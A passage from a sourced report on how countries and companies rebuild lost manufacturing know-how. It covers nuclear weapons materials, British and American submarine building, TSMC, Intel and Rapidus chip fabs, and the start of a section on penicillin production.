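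*Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, draws a more optimistic lesson. It says officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the country needed new warhead designs because it could not keep remaking old materials. The group thinks the recovery refutes this argument, because "all that was needed was to simply give some emphasis" to restarting production.

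Much of the audit supports the group. NNSA took money from the pilot plant when practice was cheapest, and GAO found that the factory's year-long delay in opening almost exactly matched the program's delay. After Code Blue, the agency solved in about a year a problem that had been on its list since 2000. But "simply" overstates the case. Code Blue missed its first deadline even with the laboratories and factories behind it, and the team had to discover something that no earlier maker had known. Money and attention let the search begin earlier and go faster, but they could not guarantee that it would take one year instead of three.

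The same audit covers a case in which extra effort failed. To refurbish the B61 bomb, NNSA needed a plastic it no longer made. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better one but could not produce it. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic. The requirement dated from the 1960s and described conditions the military no longer used. NNSA took the plastic it needed from bombs it was dismantling. It also had about two-thirds fewer bombs to refurbish, because the government had cut the stockpile. The agency met its schedule without regaining the ability to make the material, but this approach works only while there is old stock to salvage.

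### Plutonium cores

Plutonium cores are a larger and slower case. The United States stopped producing them at its Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989, and 37 years later it is still rebuilding the ability to make them. Knowledge is only one of the difficulties, because any plant that handles plutonium has to meet demanding safety standards. Losing a building, or permission to use it, stops the work even when people who know how to do it are still employed.

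This happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the country had kept the ability to make new cores. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, managers expected a short stoppage in the plutonium building, but parts of it stayed shut for nearly four years, and the laboratory had still not found a way to fully meet basic nuclear safety standards. Officials said privately that the closure had undermined the nation's ability to make cores. An internal estimate from 2013 put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. At that rate, 51 days of closure would cost as much as the Fogbank overrun.

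Rebuilding also depends on NNSA's ability to build new nuclear facilities, and its recent record is poor. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined 28 major construction projects across the weapons complex, which NNSA expects to cost a total of more than $30 billion. For the 16 projects with an approved budget and schedule, combined overruns rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025. Combined delays rose from 9 years to 30, an average of just under two years per project.

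These totals cover the whole complex, so they do not show the cost or delay of plutonium core production. Two uranium buildings at Y-12, the site that made Fogbank, account for about 80% of the extra cost and 40% of the delay. The common causes were weak project management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and rising prices. The other 12 projects have no approved budget or schedule against which to measure overruns. Eight of them were on hold, were being redesigned, had design problems or were still being assessed for how these troubles would affect their cost and schedule.

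## Rebuilding the ability to design and build ships

When the new Fogbank came out wrong, the American weapons program could tell. Britain was in a weaker position when it ordered the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1997. The shipyard had lost many of the people who could design and build a submarine, and its customer, the Ministry of Defence, had lost many of those who could judge the work. By 2009 the contract for the first three boats was £1.35 billion over its original price, an increase of more than half, and the first boat was 57 months late.

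The fullest account is *Learning from Experience* (2011), which RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, wrote for the ministry after interviewing past program managers and staff at the yard. It lists many causes of the trouble but does not measure how much each contributed, so the case is better evidence of what can go wrong after a gap than of how much harm a gap does.

### What the ministry handed over

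Up to the Vanguard class of missile submarines, which Britain began building in 1986, the ministry did much of the design itself. The naval staff set out what a new submarine had to do, and hundreds of ministry and navy engineers turned these requirements into initial drawings and a specification. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in northwest England, then produced the detailed drawings and built the boat. The ministry was the design authority, meaning it had the competence and the right to specify the design and approve changes. It also bought the reactor plant and most other major systems for the yard. About 50 of its staff worked at Barrow, where they checked construction, approved small changes on the spot and could track cost and schedule.

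Under this system the ministry had kept the Vanguard class within budget, but it believed the yard had made too much profit for the risk it took, and ministers wanted a smaller government and more competition. For the Astute, the ministry therefore made a private company the design authority, set a maximum price and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off". It cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. It also stopped recruiting to the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, whose engineers had given the ministry the competence to act as design authority.

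The ministry assumed that its experts would follow the work into industry, but many had already retired or changed careers. RAND found that nobody had planned the transfer of responsibilities. GEC Marconi, the defense company that won the contract, had never designed a submarine and did not gain the capability that the ministry had largely given up.

### A different gap for each trade

After the Cold War the ministry dropped an ambitious design meant to counter Soviet submarines and started again on a cheaper one. In RAND's view, this delayed the new design by about a decade. Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Even so, the yard never quite stopped building submarines. It launched the last Vanguard boat in September 1998, 18 months after the ministry signed the Astute contract.

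The length of the gap depended on the trade. Barrow laid no submarine keel between February 1993 and January 2001. Almost 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard. By the time the first Astute was ready for testing, the yard had not tested any submarine for about ten years, or the first boat of a new class for almost 17. The ministry had expected to reuse parts from older classes, but many of the approved makers had left the business. A single retention rate for the whole yard, like those Benkard estimated for Lockheed's factory, would hide the differences between trades.

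Barrow had filled the time with surface ships, including an oiler and amphibious ships. That work kept some people employed but taught them little about submarines, which are far more densely packed. The surface ships then competed with the Astute for the few remaining designers.

### What the ministry could no longer judge

VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard, bid for the contract with Rolls-Royce, which made the reactor plants. The only other bid came from GEC Marconi and a partner, which had little or no experience of British submarines. The ministry thought the GEC bid innovative and cheaper. One person RAND interviewed described the VSEL proposal as "an expensive and dull design", but its cost estimates turned out to be more realistic.

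In June 1995 GEC bought the Barrow yard. To preserve the competition, it agreed to keep the yard's bidding team separate from its own until the ministry had awarded the contract. The separation was meant to get the ministry a good price, but it also kept the people best able to warn the ministry from seeing GEC's bid until after the award. When the yard's staff saw the winning bid, they realized that GEC did not fully understand the task it had taken on.

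The final price of £2.4 billion was below both GEC's original bid and the ministry's own estimate. Fear that a new government might cancel the program after the coming election hurried the signing. The negotiators had cut the reserve for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million, about 5% of the price, when a complex project would normally have 10% to 15% or more.

Two technical assumptions behind the price proved wrong. The ministry expected only four of the submarine's 13 major systems to need new designs, but ten did. It also expected three-dimensional design software to save labor, but the software needed extensive adaptation for a submarine, few British designers had experience with it, and it raised costs. Modern design software was probably the right choice, but RAND criticizes the ministry for making these decisions without understanding the risks.

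Once work began, the ministry could not reliably follow it because GEC had no complete master plan and no system for tracking progress. The contract paid for quantities such as the length of pipe and cable installed, so the yard installed them before the design was finished and later had to rip some out. RAND's rule of thumb is that the computer models of the design should be about 80% complete before construction starts, but the Astute's were far from that. The extent of the trouble emerged only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the program was already over three years late.

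RAND doubts that earlier knowledge would have helped much, because the ministry had also given up its power to intervene. It had lost its oversight expertise, the knowledge people need to judge delegated work and step in when it goes wrong. Its contract also made stepping in expensive, so it was reluctant to ask for changes in case the contractor charged for them.

### Help from an American yard

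In 2003, through an agreement with the US government, the ministry brought in Electric Boat, a company in Groton, Connecticut, that had designed many of America's nuclear submarines and still had the ability to do so. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, about a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link.

According to RAND, Electric Boat's staff set up the design software and began producing the detailed drawings the yard needed. They also taught Barrow to fit more equipment into each section of the hull while the section stood on end, before joining it to the others. Barrow had previously kept its pipes to two meters or less so that one person could carry them aboard, which meant many extra welds. Electric Boat helped develop a master plan, and one of its employees eventually became project director at Barrow, responsible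 for every aspect of delivery.

Barrow's skilled workers were used to drawings with little detail and relied on experience to decide how to build from them. The new drawings specified the steps, which at first caused confusion and delay. Designers had to adapt the drawings to the workers, who also had to learn to follow them.

Conditions for the transfer were unusually good. The United States had kept designing submarines after the Cold War, and Electric Boat already knew from experience how much work it took to adapt design software to a submarine. The company was based in a closely allied country and was not competing for the Royal Navy's orders. Britain had also bought American help before. Its first nuclear submarine, *Dreadnought*, commissioned in 1963, used an American reactor plant, and Britain then designed the next class itself.

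How much of the recovery was due to Electric Boat is unclear, because the ministry changed several other things at the same time. In December 2003 it renegotiated the contract, adding about £430 million, while BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC Marconi and the yard, agreed to absorb about £250 million. The design team moved from Farnborough, near London, to Barrow, where the builders were. The ministry also began to take back its own role:

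| | Vanguard class | Astute contract, 1997 | After 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry staff at the yard | About 50 | 4 | More than 30 |
| Design authority | Ministry | Contractor | Contractor for boats 1 to 3 until they enter service; ministry for boats 4 to 7 |
| Who carried the cost risk | Ministry | Contractor, above a maximum price | Shared, with a limit on the contractor's liability |

HMS *Astute* entered service in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract. In April 2018, the ministry set up a separate organization for submarines, the Submarine Delivery Agency.

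### The British program in 2026

Britain can again design and build nuclear submarines that work, but it builds them slowly. The first Astute-class boat left Barrow just under nine years after the yard laid its keel. The sixth, HMS *Agamemnon*, left for sea trials on 23 September 2026, more than 13 years after its keel was laid (Felstead 2026, *Departure of penultimate Astute-class boat for sea trials belies threadbare UK SSN capability*). On an ordinary learning curve, the sixth boat should take less work than the first. But calendar time doesn't measure labor, and the yard had begun building a second class in the meantime. Workers cut the first steel for the fourth of the new Dreadnought-class missile submarines on the day *Agamemnon* was commissioned in September 2025 (Royal Navy 2025).

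By February 2026 the seven Astute submarines had cost more than £12 billion in total, Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*. That is up from the roughly £9 billion the ministry expected in 2011, although some of the increase is inflation. Scott blames inconsistent policy after the Cold War for declining skills and the loss of specialist suppliers. A fire in the assembly hall in October 2024 has left the delivery date of the seventh boat uncertain.

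Barrow has regained much of the workforce it lost. BAE Systems employed around 9,000 people in its submarine business there in about 2020, according to the British government's *HMS Audacious sailed from Barrow in April*. That was three times the low point, but the yard was still slow to deliver submarines. A larger workforce may not help much if most of the workers are new, and the yard has since divided its work between two classes of submarine.

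The Royal Navy also has trouble keeping the finished boats in use. By Felstead's count, *Agamemnon* was the only Astute at sea when it left Barrow. The other five completed boats were in maintenance, awaiting maintenance or out of operation, two of them since 2022 and 2023. The ministry does not comment on such counts. Felstead blames a shortage of docks, and in September 2026 the government announced £6 billion for three floating ones. The 1997 contract was supposed to make the builder responsible for several years of support, giving it a reason to design boats that were easy to maintain. The ministry dropped that clause in 2003 because the contractor could not or would not price the risk, and RAND warned in 2011 that some design choices would make the boats harder to maintain.

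The next class has started better. The preliminary design review for SSN-AUKUS, the attack submarine Britain is developing for its own navy and Australia's, ended on 1 July 2026, three months early (Langford 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). The government plans to start production in 2027 (Thomas 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). But Britain is still discovering other abilities it gave up. An official told a House of Commons committee that the ministry was rebuilding its ability to produce nuclear fuel, a cost missing from older forecasts for the program.

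### American yards without commercial orders

The United States built thousands of Liberty ships during the Second World War but now builds almost no large merchant ships. Its yards still delivered roughly 15 to 25 a year in the 1970s. After the federal government ended its construction subsidies in 1981, output fell to about five a year, well under 1% of the world total. Most of the remaining orders exist because of the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves cargo between American ports for American-built ships. These ships cost several times as much as Asian ones. When naval orders dip, American yards have little commercial work to keep designers and welders in practice.

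The Navy tried to avoid design risk on the Constellation frigate by basing it on a frigate already in service with European navies. In 2020 it ordered the ship from the Wisconsin yard of the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri. The Navy then changed the design to meet its own standards, until the share in common with the original fell from about 85% to about 15%. Construction began in 2022 with the design unfinished, and by 2024 the first ship was about three years late. In November 2025 the Navy canceled all but the first two ships. As with the Astute, the customer overestimated how much of an existing design it could reuse and let building start too early. The Navy had bought the design from a company that still knew how to design frigates, but lost most of the benefit by redrawing it.

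Submarine output is the best measure of how American naval yards are doing. Two yards, Electric Boat and Newport News in Virginia, build all the Navy's nuclear submarines. The Navy wants them to deliver two Virginia-class attack submarines and one larger Columbia-class missile submarine a year by about 2032 (Willett, 2026, *US Navy's 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*). In the years before 2026, they delivered only about 1.2 Virginias a year. Electric Boat had the skill to rescue the Astute, but it and Newport News could not build submarines as fast as their own Navy wanted.

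The latest figures are better. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*, reports that the Navy will receive four Virginias within 14 months if two boats due around the end of the year arrive on time. That is faster than the target for the class, but several late boats finishing close together are weak evidence of a steady pace. Hours worked on submarine construction rose from 22 million to nearly 29 million in a year. The yards are doing much more work, but the increase doesn't show how many more submarines they will finish, since hours also rise when each boat takes more labor.

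### Hiring, pay and orders

Navy officials told Congress in 2025 that 50% to 60% of new workers at the major American shipyards were leaving in their first year. At that rate, a yard that wants 1,000 workers with a year's experience has to hire between 2,000 and 2,500, and its experienced workers spend much of their time teaching people who will soon leave. Pay is part of the reason, because entry-level shipyard work is hard and often outdoors, and warehouse and retail jobs now pay nearly as much. A yard can therefore remain short of workers even when it has plenty of people who know how to build ships and could teach others.

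The yards have responded partly by delegating more. *Defense firms outsource sub, carrier construction amid labor woes* (Eckstein, 2022) reported that they were already looking to send work to manufacturers elsewhere if they could not attract enough workers. Outsourcing is now official policy. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the Navy's submarine programs, wants the two main yards to concentrate on fitting out, assembling and testing hull sections, while companies in places such as Alabama and Florida make more of the components. Willett reports that Gaucher has also ordered a halt to changes to the Virginia design, except those he approves himself for safety or critical operational needs.

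Lost skill seems to explain only part of the delay in submarine maintenance. Gossrow reports that cumulative delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal year 2024 to 800 in 2025 and to 500 so far in 2026. Gaucher credits spare parts that the Navy stockpiled over three years, along with faster funding and less paperwork for its roughly 27,000 suppliers. Workers would be unlikely to regain lost skills fast enough to cut delays by almost two-thirds in two years, so much of the waiting was probably for parts and approvals.

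Unstable orders do longer-lasting damage, because companies will not train people or buy machines for work that may never come. In July 2026 the Navy ordered five Columbia-class and nine Virginia-class submarines for $76.6 billion (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). An order of that size gives suppliers a reason to invest for several years ahead.

### Bringing in Korean shipbuilders

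South Korea, by contrast, has large commercial yards that have kept building ships. In December 2024 the Korean group Hanwha bought the Philly Shipyard in Philadelphia for $100 million, and it later announced plans to invest $5 billion there (Nam, 2026, *Hanwha bags 1st US Navy shipbuilding order*). Hanwha has said it wants to raise the yard's output from fewer than two ships a year to as many as 20. The South Korean government has agreed to commit $150 billion to shipbuilding cooperation with the United States.

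In late 2026 the yard won its first contract to build a ship for the US Navy. The contract is for one landing ship at $269 million, with options for three more, and the yard plans to start construction in the last quarter of 2027. The Navy is using an existing design from the Dutch shipbuilder Damen and plans to have several yards build it at once. It has hired TOTE Services to choose the yards and manage construction. TOTE recently oversaw four training ships that the Philadelphia yard built for another federal agency. For the Astute, by contrast, the ministry gave design authority to a company that had never designed a submarine.

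Hanwha is sending people as well as money to the Philadelphia yard. Nam reports that its American defense arm has had staff there since early 2026 to prepare for Navy work. In October the same company moved to take a controlling stake (Naval Today, *Hanwha Defense USA acquires controlling stake in Philly Shipyard*, 2026). Hyuk Kim, a shipbuilding veteran, became the yard's president on 2 November (Schuler, *Hanwha Philly Shipyard Names New President as U.S. Navy Expansion Accelerates*, 2026). The laser builders in Collins's study learned in the same way, from people who had done the work themselves. But Korean shipbuilders also depend on nearby suppliers and a large pool of experienced labor, which they cannot bring to Philadelphia.

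The yard has built merchant ships under foreign ownership for most of the time since the late 1990s, when the Norwegian-based group Kvaerner took over part of Philadelphia's closed naval shipyard with large public subsidies. It learned to build ships, but its prices were never low enough to sell them on the world market, so it depended on Jones Act and government orders. This history suggests that Hanwha can probably make the yard build ships reliably, but its ability to do so at a competitive price is much less certain.

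### Rebuilding inside or buying in

Barrow had to rebuild largely from within because Britain wanted its own submarines and no foreign yard could take over the work. Barrow kept control and many of its people, and Electric Boat supplied what was missing. The Americans did not arrive until six years after the contract, mostly because nobody with the power to act knew how badly the work was going. Their help might have cost less if it had come before construction began.

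Philadelphia's route should be faster, since the owner already knows how to build ships and can put its own managers in charge. The United States would regain work and jobs, but more of the capability would remain foreign, because the yard would depend on a Korean company for its methods and investment. The United States can accept this more easily for landing ships than for nuclear submarines, whose secrets it shares with very few countries. Philadelphia has yet to start building its first Navy ship under Hanwha, so the two routes cannot be compared on results.

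In both routes, the customer can undo the gains by changing the design or the orders. Both navies now try to settle designs early, which speeds up building but creates a new risk that designers will run out of work. According to Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing a quieter SSN(X) attack submarine*, the US Navy does not expect to buy the first boat of its next attack class, the SSN(X), until 2040 and is exploring using AI to help design it. With the Virginia design frozen in the meantime, the Navy will have to find other work for its submarine designers or pay to keep them together, or it could face the same shortage of designers that Britain had in 1997.

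## Bringing advanced chip production to the United States and Japan

Chipmaking is another test of whether a foreign owner can bring lost production back to a country, and it began earlier than Hanwha's work at its Philadelphia yard. In 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips under contract for companies such as Apple and Nvidia, announced a plant in Arizona. The plant has made chips in volume since late 2024. During those years, the American company Intel tried to recover a manufacturing lead it had lost to TSMC, and Japan set up a new company, Rapidus, to make chips far more advanced than any then made in Japan.

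Governments subsidized all three because they feared depending on Taiwan, an island that China claims. The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 12% in 2020. Japanese companies sold roughly half the world's chips in the late 1980s and about a tenth three decades later.

### Why chipmaking depends on know-how

A chip factory, or fab, makes hundreds of chips at a time on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away and clean the surface, then repeat the process until billions of transistors and their wiring are in place. The most advanced chips require more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, and a fault at almost any of them can ruin a chip. If each step spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37% would survive 1,000 steps, compared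 with 90% if each spoiled one in ten thousand. The share of chips that work, called the yield, largely determines what a chip costs, because a wafer costs about the same to process whether it produces 300 good chips or 30.

Engineers raise the yield by tracing a defect to a step, changing a temperature or a gas flow, running more wafers and checking that the fix has not caused problems in a later step. Much of what they learn applies only to a particular process or machine, and some of it is not recorded in manuals.

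The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the tools that print the finest patterns, and it sells them to TSMC, Intel and Rapidus, so the difference between these companies lies mostly in what their engineers can do with the tools. Intel dealt with this problem in the 1990s through a policy it named Copy Exactly, under which it built each new fab as a duplicate of a working one, down to details that had no known effect. A company that copies this way may never learn which details matter, just as the makers of Fogbank never knew about its impurity, but it can still build new fabs as long as it has a working one to copy.

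### TSMC's first plant in Arizona

TSMC agreed in May 2020 to build a $12 billion plant on the edge of Phoenix and planned to start production in 2024. It hired American engineers and flew about 600 of them to Tainan, Taiwan, in 2021, according to a 2024 report by the news site Rest of World, which interviewed more than 20 current and former employees. The engineers trained for more than a year at Fab 18, TSMC's most advanced mass-production plant.

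Collins's laser builders had learned similarly, on a much smaller scale. But the trainees said they mostly watched. Nearly all the talk in the plant was in Mandarin or Taiwanese, and the colleagues assigned to help were often too busy to translate or new to that production line. One trainee compared it to watching a math teacher solve 500 problems without ever trying one yourself. Dozens or more quit before the training ended. These accounts come from interviews with anonymous employees, some of whom had already left, so they probably overstate the discontent. But the complaint about too little practice fits the other evidence on tacit knowledge.

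When the trainees moved to Arizona in late 2022, hundreds of Taiwanese engineers came too. By early 2024 the plant employed about 2,200 people, and TSMC had sent about half of them from Taiwan. One American engineer said managers kept the important tasks for the Taiwanese, which again left the Americans short of practice.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" (Gordon 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). The shortage was of workers who could build a chip plant and install its equipment, not of workers who could run one. Liu said the company might have to fly in technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Construction unions complained of safety hazards and suspected that TSMC wanted cheap Taiwanese labor. Gordon also pointed to a slump in chip sales, which gave the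 company less reason to hurry. Intel was building two fabs near Phoenix, so TSMC was probably competing with it for the region's experienced workers.

The delay was shorter than announced. The fab made its first trial wafers in April 2024 and, according to TSMC, began high-volume production in the fourth quarter of that year, about four and a half years after TSMC announced the project. That met the original target, at least by the company's definition of high volume.

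In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said on a webinar that the yield in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to a participant cited in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024). The figure described early trial production. TSMC has since claimed only that the yield is "comparable" to Taiwan's, which is the safer claim to rely on.

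Matching Taiwan so early was still impressive, but the Arizona plant had help. It used N4, a process TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years, so engineers there had found many of its faults. Half the staff came from Taiwan, and many of the others had trained there. The second shift at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied had a similar head start.

### Output and later plants

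Only the first of TSMC's Arizona fabs is making chips so far. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). One device can contain several chips, and the figure does not measure how much of Apple's supply comes from Phoenix. The chip designer AMD has also tested and approved server processors made at the fab.

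The other fabs are at earlier stages. Workers finished the second building in 2025, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that equipment would not start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026. The third fab should get its equipment from September 2027, and the site for the fourth was being prepared. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, once a building is finished, engineers need months to install the first group of tools and make them work together, and then up to a year to qualify the production lines.

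TSMC first planned to open the second fab in 2026, then delayed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the opening up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for more chips, according to Focus Taiwan.

Arizona gets each new generation of chips well after Taiwan does. Process names once referred to the size of a chip's features in nanometers, but now they only mark generations. Of the four processes in the table, N4 is the oldest and A14 the newest.

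| Process | TSMC's first volume production | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| N3 | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) |
| N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade (target) |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date announced |

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. Most of the increase is for additional plants, so it does not measure cost overruns. At the December ceremony, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC corrected the figure, saying that the extra $100 billion its chairman had mentioned was already part of the $265 billion (Coglianese, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*).

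### Expensive, but not futile

The best-known sceptic was Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987 after 25 years at Texas Instruments and retired in 2018. In April 2022 he called the American attempt to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility." He knew from TSMC's small plant in Washington State, which had run since the 1990s, that costs there had stayed about 50% above Taiwan's. He also doubted that the United States had enough manufacturing talent. He said that if a machine broke down at one in the morning, it would be fixed by two in Taiwan but not until the next day in the United States.

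TSMC's Arizona plant was matching Taiwan's yields despite some doubts that its two workforces could work together. Less than a year earlier, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson had told Rest of World that TSMC had tried to make Arizona Taiwanese and that "it's just not going to work." He may have been right about the strain on the staff.

Chang was more accurate about cost. The most direct evidence is TSMC's forecast, in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that its new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. On that quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion, 2 to 3 points is $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The forecast covers fabs in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona. In July 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that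 chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5% and 20% more. A buyer's price can differ from the cost of production, so Chang's figure of 50% could still be about right for some chips.

TSMC can afford the expense because its gross margin is 67.7% and customers want more chips than it can make. Its Arizona subsidiary's profit is less secure, falling from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (about $1.4 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). By July 2026 Chen was reporting that the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits.

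The American government helped pay for the Arizona plant. For the first three fabs, which would cost $65 billion, it offered $6.6 billion in grants, $5 billion in loans and a 25% tax credit. If the whole investment qualified, the credit would be worth about $16 billion, more than twice the grants. The government had also threatened tariffs on imported chips, with relief for companies that built in the United States. Nobody can say how much of the plant would exist without this pressure. Chang's forecast was about whether American production could compete on the open market, and the Arizona plant has not had to do that.

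### Who holds the knowledge

The Arizona plant meets two of the three measures of success, since its chips work and customers accept the price. It does not meet the third, because the United States still depends on a Taiwanese company, which kept the capability and moved some of its people to Arizona. No American company learned to make N4 chips as a result.

TSMC is careful to keep control of its production abroad. In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was discussing a plant with Terafab, Elon Musk's chipmaking project in Texas. He was open to TSMC building it alone or with a partner but insisted that TSMC would have to run it, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能* (2026). Taiwan's government also limits how advanced a process TSMC may use abroad. The company develops its new processes in Taiwan, where it is building another 13 fabs and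 packaging plants. An Arizona fab cut off from Taiwan could perhaps keep making its current chips, but it would have no source for the next generation.

Chip production also depends on packaging. A finished processor may combine several pieces of silicon, which a packaging plant connects and encloses. In 2025 the first Nvidia wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for this work. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026.

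The United States has gained some independence. Once TSMC completes the fabs it had announced by early 2025, about 30% of its capacity for N2 and more advanced chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. A war or blockade around Taiwan would then do less damage. TSMC also plans a research center in Arizona. Engineers who trained in Tainan can take other jobs in Phoenix, and suppliers have followed TSMC to Arizona, so some of the shared skills whose loss Pisano and Shih described may return. But TSMC's bargaining power has also grown, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that the company asserts it more and more openly.

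### Intel's attempt to catch up

Intel never stopped making chips, and it led the industry for decades. But a manufacturing process due around 2016 did not reach volume production until 2019, and in July 2020 Intel admitted that defects had delayed the next one by about a year. By then TSMC was ahead, and it later made some of the most advanced parts of Intel's processors.

Intel's fabs were busy throughout, so organizational forgetting does not explain this loss well. Intel was learning, but more slowly than a competitor that made chips for almost everybody and so had far more wafers and designs to learn from. A company can therefore fall behind without handing anything over. The companies ahead of Intel were its competitors and were not willing to teach it, so its engineers had to work out the new processes themselves.

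In 2021 Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised five new manufacturing processes in four years and offered to make chips for other companies. The board pushed him out in December 2024, and Intel's manufacturing business lost more than $13 billion that year. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised.

The last of the five processes, 18A, went into volume production in Arizona in late 2025. Laptops with the new chips went on sale in January 2026, about four and a half years after Gelsinger announced the plan. In July 2026 an analyst asked Wei about competitors with money or government support, including Intel. Wei replied that there was "no shortcut" and that a customer needs about five years to adopt a new technology and bring it to volume production.

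Intel's 18A process worked, but its early yields were too low to make chips at a competitive cost. Reuters reported in August 2025 that only about 10% of the new laptop chips met Intel's specifications that summer, a figure the company disputed. In October its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that yields were good enough to supply the product but too low for proper profit margins. Lip-Bu Tan, Gelsinger's successor, said in January 2026 that yields were on plan but still below where he wanted them.

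Outside customers were slow to commit to Intel. In July 2025 it warned that it might drop its next manufacturing process, 14A, unless it won a large outside customer. A year later, on TSMC's call, one analyst said that several American companies were talking to TSMC's rivals, and another thought that EMIB-T, Intel's method of packaging chips, was gaining ground. Wei welcomed the extra packaging capacity because a shortage of TSMC's own was holding back its customers. Intel can use this demand for packaging, but it comes partly from TSMC's shortage and could shrink when the shortage ends.

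### Rapidus and Japan's two routes

By 2020 the most advanced processor-type chips made in Japan belonged to the 40-nanometer generation, which was more than ten years old. Rapidus, which eight large companies including Toyota and Sony founded in August 2022, plans to go straight to 2-nanometer chips and mass-produce them in 2027. The founders put in ¥7.3 billion (about $50 million), while the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion (more than $11 billion) by 2025.

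Rapidus combined all three ways of regaining a capability. In December 2022 it licensed a 2-nanometer technology from IBM and then sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn it. Many of its early recruits were veterans of Japan's older chipmakers. Rapidus has to work out the rest itself, because IBM can teach only part of the job. IBM made the first 2-nanometer test chip in 2021, but it had paid another company $1.5 billion to take its fabs in 2015. It knows how to make the transistors in a laboratory but has never mass-produced them at a good yield.

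Rapidus started a pilot line on the northern island of Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed working transistors that July. Working transistors are weak evidence of yield, the share of complete chips that work, and the company had published no yield figure by early 2026. Its best-known prospective customer was Tenstorrent, a small American designer of AI chips whose orders alone could not fill a fab.

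Taiwan offers an encouraging precedent. In 1976 a Taiwanese government research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. TSMC grew out of that institute, but it did not pass Intel until about four decades after the license. It spent much of that time learning from making older chips for customers who did not need the newest, a business Rapidus does not have.

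Like the United States, Japan has also brought in TSMC. The company built a fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, with Sony and other Japanese partners and up to ¥476 billion (about $3 billion) in subsidies. The fab went from announcement to volume production in a little over three years, faster than Arizona, though it makes much older types of chips. TSMC is now adding a 3-nanometer fab in Japan. If that plan holds, Japan will have a TSMC-run source of advanced chips even if Rapidus fails. Rapidus is a more expensive attempt to have Japan own the knowledge itself.

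### Why Arizona was an easy case

All three projects received public money, so none shows what a company could do without it. TSMC also had enormous scale and customers who wanted every chip it could make, during an AI boom that few people foresaw in 2020. Intel had scale too but no partner to teach it, and Rapidus was small, although it did have such a partner. The slower progress of Intel and Rapidus suggests that subsidies alone do not restore a capability, but the three cases differ in too many ways to show which missing factor mattered most.

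TSMC was also unusually willing to teach the workers in Arizona, because it employed them and owned the plant, so it risked little by sharing what it knew. A supplier has much less reason to teach a customer that wants to stop buying from it.

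## Bringing drug ingredient production home

Chinese makers of penicillin have no reason to teach their Indian customers to make it themselves. An Indian company began making the drug's base material again anyway, and has since spent much of its effort asking the government for protection from cheap imports. Its experience suggests that the knowledge behind old medicines can often be recovered, and that the main obstacles are price, the scale a plant needs to compete, environmental rules and regulatory approval. Penicillin is a fair test of this idea because one large European plant never stopped making it, while other countries lost their production and had to start again.

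### From sugar to capsule

The active ingredient is the substance in a medicine that treats the patient. Making it takes a series of steps, and a different company, often in a different country, may carry out each one. Turning the ingredient into tablets or capsules is the last and simplest stage.

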